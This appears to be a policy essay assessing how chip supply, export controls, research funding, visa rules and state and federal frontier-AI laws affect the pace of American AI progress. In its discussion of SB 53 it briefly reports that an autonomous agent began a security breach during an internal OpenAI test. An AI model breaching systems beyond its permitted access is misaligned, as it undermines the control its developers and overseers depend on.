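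Suppose that in one month the industry can print 100,000 processors, make 600,000 stacks of memory and package 70,000 finished chips. If each chip needs eight stacks, there is enough memory for 75,000 chips, but the packaging plants can finish only 70,000. Printing another 20,000 processors would not increase output. More packaging capacity would increase it to 75,000 chips, and then memory would be the limit.

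Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power sold worldwide grows about 2.5 times. Unless compute is becoming much more expensive, the two companies must be taking a growing share of it. The shortage may therefore do more to keep universities and new firms from ambitious work than to slow progress on the best models.

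### Subsidised factories and tariffs

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for building chip factories in the United States. That equals about 17 days of combined capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at their third-quarter pace. A chip factory takes far longer to build than a data centre. TSMC announced its first large factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

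It is uncertain whether the factories would have been built without the grants. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory two years before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, though it was already counting on government support. It expanded its plans several times afterwards, so the grants may have influenced the later factories more than the first. In 2025, Nvidia processors made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so making more of them in Arizona would not by itself have produced more finished chips.

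These factories are mainly meant to protect the supply of chips against a war or blockade around Taiwan. They could be well worth the money for that reason even if they don't speed up AI in an ordinary year.

Tariffs have the opposite effect because they make imports more expensive, but the administration has so far mostly kept them off AI hardware. In April 2025 Trump exempted computers, servers and chips from the broad tariffs he had just announced. In January 2026 he put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres. Without such exemptions, a 25% tariff would have cost buyers more than ten times what they gain from full expensing, which is worth about 2% of a server's price. Tariffs on steel and copper make buildings and electrical equipment more expensive, but these are a small part of the cost of an AI data centre.

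### What export controls do to American progress

Export controls on chips could affect American AI by leaving more chips for American buyers, reducing the income that chipmakers spend on research, or slowing Chinese rivals.

The case of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, suggests that export licensing has had little effect on American supply. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Something other than American permission was holding up the sales,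 so the licences made no difference to supply in either country during those months.

If all 880,000 approved H200s had shipped to China, the effect on American buyers would have been moderate. Broadcom, which helps to make Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that these had the computing power of 2 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. An H200 has roughly the processing speed of an H100, so all the approved H200s together would have had less than half the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped that quarter. But Chinese buyers might have ordered many more H200s if sales had gone smoothly.

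Lost sales in China could also slow American chip design, since Nvidia pays for research out of its income. The effect seems likely to be small at present, because Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion even though it had sold few, if any, H200s in China. Losing the market permanently could matter more if it helped a Chinese competitor grow large enough to win customers elsewhere.

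Export controls have their strongest effect on China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the giant site in Tennessee that SpaceX now owns. Export controls are probably one reason for the difference, along with the difficulty of making advanced chips. But a larger American lead does not mean faster American progress, and it could even reduce the pressure on American developers to spend.

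Export controls slow Chinese developers only if companies cannot avoid them. Until November, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department's overseas-computing rule, issued on 16 November, targets this practice. A week later the department also restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Some overseas operators may now look for American tenants instead of Chinese ones, which would slightly increase the compute available to American developers.

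Congress may go further if it passes the annual defence bill with the pending chip bills attached. An updated AI OVERWATCH Act that lawmakers circulated in November would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying top-end chips or using them remotely, Lau and colleagues report.

A permanent ban on chip sales to China would stop a later president from reopening sales the way Trump did with the H200. It would add little to American supply while Nvidia is not shipping H200s to China. American buyers would still compete with buyers in Europe and the Gulf for the same chips, whereas the Gain AI Act of 2025 would have given American buyers priority.

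## Federal research funding and immigration rules

AI developers need good methods and researchers as well as chips and power. Federal grants have paid for some of those methods, and federal visa rules affect how many researchers can work in the United States. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has cancelled research grants and made several kinds of visa harder to get. If private progress depends on this public support, withdrawing it should slow AI innovation, though the effect might not appear for many years.

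### From grant to product

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards for good results and learns to repeat what worked. Developers use it to train the reasoning models behind much of the rapid progress since late 2024. Andrew Barto, of the University of Massachusetts, and his former student Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for developing much of the theory.

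In *Federal Funding of Academic Research*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Barto describes how the government funded reinforcement learning research. The Air Force's research office began paying for it in 1977, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) later took over. Both required only reports in return. Barto and Sutton published their textbook in 1998. In 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program trained partly with reinforcement learning, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which the NSF calls a watershed moment for AI. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, 47 years after the first grant.

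The NSF, which has an interest in the claim, says its grants made Barto's contributions possible. Other people might have found the same methods. Christopher Watkins worked out one of the central algorithms in a 1989 Cambridge thesis. Without the American grants, reinforcement learning would probably still have arrived, but later. Federal funders were not especially far-sighted either. Barto told Axios that at times he could get no funding because his topic was out of fashion (*Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, 2025).

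The ImageNet data set took much less time to matter. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision specialist, arrived at Princeton in January 2007 and had an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). Fellbaum worked on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and that federal agencies had helped to fund. Li's team collected millions of pictures to match WordNet's nouns and presented the result in 2009 (Li and Deng, 2017, *Where have we been?*). Someone who was studying computer science at Princeton at the time recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI, looked like a backwater. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet's annual contest by a wide margin, and companies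 began hiring people who could build them.

Public money played a more mixed part here. The 2009 paper credits an NSF grant to one member of the team and money from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. The NSF deserves more credit for the field than for the data set, since it has put more than $1 billion into computer vision since the late 1960s, according to its *Decoding the Visual World*. The Toronto group relied largely on Canadian public funding, so American companies benefited from Canada's research budget, just as foreign companies benefit from the American one.

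### Why companies leave this research to others

Knowledge spillovers are what economists call the benefits that other organisations get from one organisation's research. A company that discovers a better way to train models can patent little of it. Its researchers publish papers or take jobs with rivals, and competitors can often work out the method from the finished product. Because others share the benefits, the company spends too little on research, just as no single developer would pay for the $5 million test in the earlier example.

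Long delays before research pays off make companies even less willing to fund it. Suppose a project has a one in twenty chance of creating $1 billion of value in 30 years, for an expected value of $50 million. A company that wants a 10% annual return would value that at about $2.9 million today. If it expects to keep a fifth of the gain, the project is worth only about $570,000 to it. A government that counts everyone's gain and accepts a 3% return would value the same project at about $20 million. A $5 million grant would be a good use of public money, even though no such company would fund the project.

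By contrast, developers have a strong reason to pay for projects themselves when the results come quickly. A developer that finds a better training method in March can sell a better model in September, before its rivals catch up.

AI companies have also become more secretive. Developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without the training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Secrecy lets a company keep more of the gain from its discoveries, which gives it more reason to invest. But universities and new firms learn less from those discoveries, so open research has become more valuable to them.

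### What has happened to the money

The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, less than half its previous budget. Congress gave it $8.75 billion, according to Granted AI (2026), which sells services to grant applicants. For fiscal 2027, a Senate bill would provide $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Congress has not yet settled the amount, and the temporary funding law expires on 11 December, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026) by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) describes a collapse in the agency's standing with the executive branch and constant defense of it by the congressional committees that set its budget.

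Researchers can still lose money that Congress has approved. By 29 August 2025 the administration had cancelled 1,552 NSF grants with about $860 million unspent, according to Physics Today, which used data from Grant Witness, a largely volunteer database of cancelled grants. Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) put the unspent value of grants that were still cancelled in June 2026 at $762 million. Grant Witness changed its method between the two counts, so the difference doesn't show how much money researchers got back.

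Computing lost relatively little. In Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, an undated and smaller count, the computer science directorate accounts for 85 of 1,043 cancelled grants and $45 million of the about $616 million lost. Programmes for teaching science and mathematics lost $323 million, more than half the total. Officials seem to have cancelled many grants because of their political associations. In May 2025 an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, wrote that the White House had sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated", according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*.

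More of the disruption in 2026 came from undistributed money. The NSF did not distribute $1.4 billion of its fiscal 2026 research money, about a fifth of the total, according to press reports relayed by UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion in research funds*. The agency said it had moved the money to its own priorities, in line with the administration's. In *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026), a founder of Grant Witness reported that new grants had slowed "to a trickle" and that the agency had suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, over claims that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding.

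AI researchers could gain from some of this. Two sources told the New York Times that the administration wants to spend the $1.4 billion on priorities including AI and quantum computing. But a list of priorities would probably have left out both earlier examples, because Barto and Sutton borrowed from the psychology of animal learning and ImageNet depended on a linguist's database. Social and behavioural science, where a similar project might start today, lost 266 grants, according to Grant Witness.

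The administration has kept or started some programmes aimed directly at AI. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, is still much smaller than its designers intended. The federal task force that planned it in 2023 estimated a cost of $2.6 billion over six years, whereas the NSF's 2025 call for an organisation to run its successor offered up to $35 million over five. That sum covers coordination but not the computers, many of which agencies and companies provide. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced more than $320 million for the Genesis Mission. The mission mainly applies AI to physics, chemistry and other sciences, so it would mostly affect the diffusion of AI, though its automated laboratories could also produce new data.

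### Computing power in universities

Universities have far less computing power than companies. AI chips worldwide had the combined computing power of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI, and large technology companies drove most of the growth. Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas that the NSF is funding for scientists in every field across the country to share, is designed to have about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If each is equivalent to two and a half H100s, Horizon has about 0.06% of the world's total.

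Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and universities produced one on their own. Five more came from companies and universities working together.

How much this matters depends on how much computing the next advance needs. Barto and Sutton worked on small problems with the modest computers of their time, and the Toronto group trained its 2012 network on two graphics cards made for video games. Some research still works at a small scale. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built a model that achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers), mainly through careful selection of training data. But a university cannot easily study behaviour that appears only in the largest models, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Public computing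 time would help most with ideas that need more computing than a single laboratory can afford but far less than a frontier training run. Few companies have much reason to test such ideas for outsiders.

### Researchers and visas

Most leading AI researchers in the United States appear to be foreign-born. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers people whose papers a top AI conference accepted in 2022. Of the best of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, though the country of a first degree is only a proxy for the country of birth.

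Companies hire many of these people on the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. On 19 September 2025, Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers. It applied mainly to people outside the country. Foreign graduates of American universities who switched from a student visa without leaving were exempt, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* (2026). Standard renewals were also exempt, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026).

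Courts have stopped the government from collecting the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026), and an appeals court declined to pause his ruling. Trump still extended the fee for another year in September, and a California judge blocked it again on September 30. The immigration service says it intends to collect the money if it wins in court (National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026), so employers who now hire from abroad cannot be sure of the final cost.

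The White House says the $100,000 fee cut requests for H-1B visas from abroad by nearly 97% and registrations by the largest outsourcing firms fell 92%, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). These claims concern H-1B workers in general, most of whom do not work on frontier AI. Frontier developers may have benefited from a separate December 2025 rule, which replaced the random visa lottery with one that favours higher wages. Registrations fell by nearly 40%, and a laboratory that pays a researcher several hundred thousand dollars now has a much better chance of getting them a visa.

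A proposed permanent fee of $103,265 is a greater threat to new firms, and it would also cover foreign graduates already in the United States. A start-up with $3 million that hired three of these graduates would spend about a tenth of its money on fees. A large company that hired a thousand would pay about $103 million, which Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital expenditure in little more than an hour. The fee would apply only to visas under the annual cap, from which universities are exempt.

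The rules for students have changed even more often. The State Department suspended student visa interviews in May 2025, then resumed them with wider checks of applicants' social media, according to UA.News' *New international student enrollment in the US falls 18%* (2026). In July 2026 the Homeland Security Department published a rule limiting most student stays to four years, less than many doctorates take. A federal judge struck it down on 16 November, National Law Review reported in *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). The next day another judge suspended the government's new limits on internships that students take for credit, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). Homeland Security has also proposed charging colleges up to $100,000 for each student they recommend for Optional Practical Training (OPT), Higher Ed Dive reports in *International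 student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* (2026). OPT lets graduates work in the country for up to three years.

Fewer foreign students are arriving, but the decline is very uneven. The table's enrolment figures for 2025/26 come from *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026). The autumn 2026 figures are early ones. Those for new students and OPT come from a survey of about 800 colleges, and those for master's and doctoral students come from government visa records cited in *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* (Yeni Şafak, 2026).

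| Group | Change in 2025/26 | Change in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New international students | −18% | −15% |
| Master's students | −22% | −15% |
| Doctoral students | +3% | +6% |
| Graduates working under OPT | +14% | −6% |

Doctoral students do much of the research in university laboratories, and their numbers are still rising. Those numbers cover all subjects, so they could hide a fall in AI alone, but there is no sign of a collapse. Many master's students go into engineering jobs, so losing them would affect new firms and companies that adopt AI before it affected frontier developers.

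The figures on experienced researchers are more worrying. By Stanford HAI's count, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 89% between 2017 and 2025, with a fall of 80% in the last year. Arrivals were therefore still about 55% of their 2017 level in 2024, then dropped to 11% in 2025. The timing fits the change of policy, but net arrivals (arrivals minus departures) peaked in 2022, so part of the decline began under Biden.

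The United States still gains more AI researchers than it loses, but average net arrivals fell from 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, the yearly gain fell from about 3,900 people to about 300, or about 0.1% of the roughly 220,000 AI authors and inventors already in the country. The data exclude talent in China. Each person also counts equally, whether a promising graduate student or a leading researcher, so the totals could hide the loss of a few very important people.

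### What public research returns

Estimates of the return to public research are high. *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, examines how American productivity changed after large shifts in federal research budgets since the Second World War. It estimates a return of 140% or more on non-defence research, meaning that an extra dollar of accumulated research adds at least $1.40 a year to business output. It does not find a similar effect for defence research. The Air Force's grant to Barto would count as defence research, so an average return is a poor guide to the value of a single project.

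These estimates apply only loosely to AI. They cover all federally funded research, including medicine and agriculture, and they measure productivity across the economy, which depends as much on the spread of discoveries as on the discoveries themselves. They also come mainly from decades when no field had private investment on the scale of AI today. An extra public dollar might add less now because companies already fund most of the obvious projects, or it might add more because a useful discovery would quickly reach companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to apply it. Some of the gains would go to developers in other countries, so the return to the United States is lower than the return to the world.

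### Whether the frontier still needs universities

There is a good case that government money no longer matters much at the frontier of AI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models, in 2017. OpenAI turned reinforcement learning into commercial reasoning models. Private investors now also back risky ventures, as they did when they funded DeepMind in 2010, years before it had a product. Federal spending on civilian AI research is tiny compared with what the largest technology companies invest.

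Defenders of public research reply that companies mostly apply methods developed at universities and hire people trained there. The argument about training is the stronger one. About 42% of AI authors and inventors in the United States have doctorates, according to Stanford HAI, and federal grants pay many doctoral students' salaries. A laboratory can offer a researcher millions of dollars, but that mostly moves people between laboratories and does little to train new researchers in the next few years.

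The claim about methods is harder to judge, because it depends on whether progress will keep coming from the methods companies already have. If larger training runs and better reinforcement learning are enough for another decade, missing a university discovery would slow frontier AI very little. If those methods stop producing progress, the shortage of alternatives could be serious, and it would be too late to fund them. If Anthropic's plan to have AI do more of the building of the next AI succeeded, it would weaken both halves of the reply, since the company would need fewer trained people and could search for new methods itself.

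The size of the companies' budgets therefore supports the argument's first premise, on private incentives, over the next few years, but it is much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

### How soon a slowdown would appear

Within two years, the cuts and visa rules could reduce the number of people trying out ideas. A professor who loses a grant may have to let staff go within months, and a new firm may drop a foreign candidate as soon as a visa fee makes them unaffordable. The fall in new master's students in 2025 means fewer graduates looking for engineering jobs in 2027. Frontier developers could also lose some hires from abroad, but they can offer many of these people jobs in London or Toronto, so their research would continue with less of it done in the United States.

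A shortage of newly trained researchers would take about five years or more to affect frontier AI research, since a student who began a doctorate in 2025 will typically finish around 2030. The number of foreign doctoral students has been rising so far, so grant cuts look more dangerous for this group than visa rules do. A university without grants admits fewer students from any country.

Of the cuts' effects, a lack of new methods would take the longest to notice. ImageNet took about five years to go from its start at Princeton to the result that made it famous, and reinforcement learning took 39 years to go from its first grant to AlphaGo. Congress could restore a budget in a year, but a research group that has broken up takes much longer to rebuild. The best models could keep improving at the usual pace before anyone noticed the lack of new methods, so a steady rise in the Epoch Capabilities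 Index through 2028 would not be evidence that the cuts were harmless.

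## State laws on frontier models and the fight over preemption

A law that held frontier developers back would have an effect much sooner than a cut in research funding would, because companies have to comply as soon as it applies. The argument's second premise was that the United States has no such law. Congress has never passed one. California's legislature did in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

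That bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year. If a model caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

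The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recounts the campaign against the bill. An OpenAI executive warned that it might slow progress. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about its effect on the state's "innovation economy". Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

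Nobody can check these warnings directly, because SB 1047 never took effect. The warnings were mostly about a power to keep a model off the market. Later state laws have much less to do with that power, so a good record under them is weak evidence that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

### What three states now require

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had led the ImageNet project. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

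SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Every developer the law covers must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

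New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Legislators originally voted to bar developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law before signing it in December 2025. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

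Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws appears to require a licence to train or release a model.

Premise 2 has therefore been literally false since January 2026, and what matters is whether the laws add enough work to slow anyone down.

### How much work the laws add

The largest developers already did much of what SB 53 requires. The table compares the main duties with their earlier practice.

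| Duty under SB 53 | What the largest developers already did | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published one by February 2025 | Fines for a company that breaks its own plan |
| Publish a report with each new model | Most did, sometimes late | A deadline, which is the day of release |
| Report critical incidents to the state | They disclosed some incidents when they chose to | A deadline and a fixed recipient |
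| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | They published little about this | Regular new paperwork |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Company policies varied | Legal protection against retaliation |

The deadline for model reports could delay a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. If Google had held the model back until the card was ready, and the best models were improving by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, users would have had a model about 0.8 points weaker for three weeks. But a company that knows the deadline can write the report while it tests the model.

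SB 53 requires companies to report critical incidents, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a breach that an autonomous agent began during an internal test. The breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it as a loss of control. A duty this narrow costs companies little to comply with, but it also gives officials less information.

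A generous estimate of the cost to a large developer might be $15 million a year, which would cover 20 people working full time on the three laws at $500,000 each and $5 million for outside audits. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every seven hours in the first half of 2026. The fines are small and add little pressure. The maximum for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, although a public accusation that a company broke its own safety plan could cost it far more in lost customers and lawsuits.

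Progress shows no sign of slowing either. The top score on the Epoch index rose about as fast in SB 53's first eight months as in the year before, or faster. Eight months is a short period to judge by, and developers had probably planned most of the year's models before the law applied.

The best-known delays of 2026 came from companies holding models back after their own safety tests and from federal export controls on one model, not from state laws.

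### The patchwork argument

The usual argument against state AI laws is that there are too many of them. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, Broadband Breakfast reports. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a panel in May 2026 that a patchwork of state laws "could disrupt innovation" at a critical time (*AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

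Two laws can differ without conflicting. If California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, a company can comply with both laws by reporting to both states within 72 hours, though it would have to file an extra form. Laws conflict only when a company cannot comply with both, for example because one requires what the other forbids.

Keith reports that Schruers gave an example of a near-conflict at the 1 December panel. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict how they collect or keep the personal information that would prove a user's age. Schruers also worries that states will define AI products differently. These problems are real for a company that runs a chatbot or an app, but they do not come from the three frontier laws. A developer that meets the strictest version of each duty in the table would probably satisfy all three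 states.

Most state AI laws regulate how companies use AI, and complying with them tends to take a larger share of revenue from small firms. If complying with one state's law on AI in hiring cost any firm $50,000, mainly for legal advice and record-keeping, a software company with revenue of $2 million that sells in ten states with such laws would pay $500,000, a quarter of its revenue. A frontier developer with revenue of $40 billion would pay the same amount, about 0.001% of its revenue. Schruers expects some smaller businesses to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, has no exemption for small firms.

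Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, disputes the whole argument. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), he says there is no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws, and notes that they have put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees. This is persuasive for large companies, since a firm that can spend so much on politics can afford compliance lawyers, but a start-up with 15 employees usually has neither the lawyers nor the money for politics.

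The patchwork argument would apply to frontier developers if even one state passed a law like SB 1047. A developer would then have to delay a model everywhere or withhold it from that state's residents, and few companies would want to lose the California market. The strictest state would in effect set the national rule, regardless of how many other states had passed laws.

### Attempts to override the states

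Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a ten-year moratorium tied to federal funding. Another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, moved to strip it out, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill for fiscal 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

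Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the Commerce Department's review had stalled by May, National Law Review reported. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The campaign had produced no court ruling by late November, Broadband Breakfast reports.

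Political pressure may have worked better than litigation. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's law, which covered AI systems that make important decisions about people. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a version that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The suits may have influenced the change, though it mainly eased the burden on companies that use AI in their business.

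In Utah, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 had the same computing threshold as SB 53 and would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the senate, so the administration probably helped to prevent a fourth frontier law. Its failure made little difference to large developers, since California already required most of the same work. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

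The administration also continued to press Congress for preemption. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) explains that the White House framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", while leaving states free to enforce general laws, protect children and decide where companies may build data centres. Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

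Blackburn, who had blocked the first moratorium, now proposed preemption herself in a bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In exchange, AI developers would have had a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to their users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. None of the three state frontier laws imposes a duty that broad. Developers would no longer have had to meet the states' reporting requirements, but they would have faced a much less predictable risk of being sued.

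### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a different trade on 4 June 2026, in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate their use by people and companies. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation would cost up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

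DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft's preemption clause could reach all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office instead said the bill would "federalize" them. Frontier developers would have faced more regulation than before, because California has no audit requirement and Illinois's does not start until 2028. The draft would also have raised annual funding for CAISI, the government's testing centre, from $15 million to $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

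The draft would have replaced a set of light duties with a heavier one, which weakens the claim that preemption is mainly a way to speed up frontier AI development. Smaller companies would have gained more, because the draft would also have preempted AB 2013 and part of a California law on labelling AI-generated content.

Two technology trade groups backed the draft, while unions, consumer groups and the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected it. The co-chairs said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that states could no longer go further than federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for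 frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping preemption makes it harmful overall.

The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It wanted preemption but disliked the audits, while many Democrats took the opposite position. To pass, a bill needs support from both groups or from a large majority of one.

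### The FRONTIER Act and its rewrite

Saxena reports that the sponsors divided most of the draft into 11 bills, which cleared the House Science Committee in July but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The thresholds for AI development spending cover the previous 36 months.

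| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed independent verifier continuing access to its records |

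Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, says the bill affects only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is nearly right, because an ordinary start-up cannot afford to train a model of this size. But a young laboratory with $60 million in revenue that had spent $1.2 billion on development would be a large developer under this bill, though its revenue would be well below the $500 million threshold in SB 53. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would fall outside the upper tier of both the bill and SB 53.

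The bill's emergency power is the part that could slow a developer. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to a federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day per violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

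If the secretary used both orders in full and kept a leading model off the market for 135 days, its developer would fall about 5 points behind where it would have been, at a rate of 14 points a year. The best available model would probably fall behind by much less, because rivals are often only weeks behind. But other developers might delay their releases to avoid the same treatment, which would make the effect larger.

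The bill would also limit the federal government. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so companies would face one known procedure with a right of appeal. A developer that fears improvised orders might value this more than relief from state paperwork.

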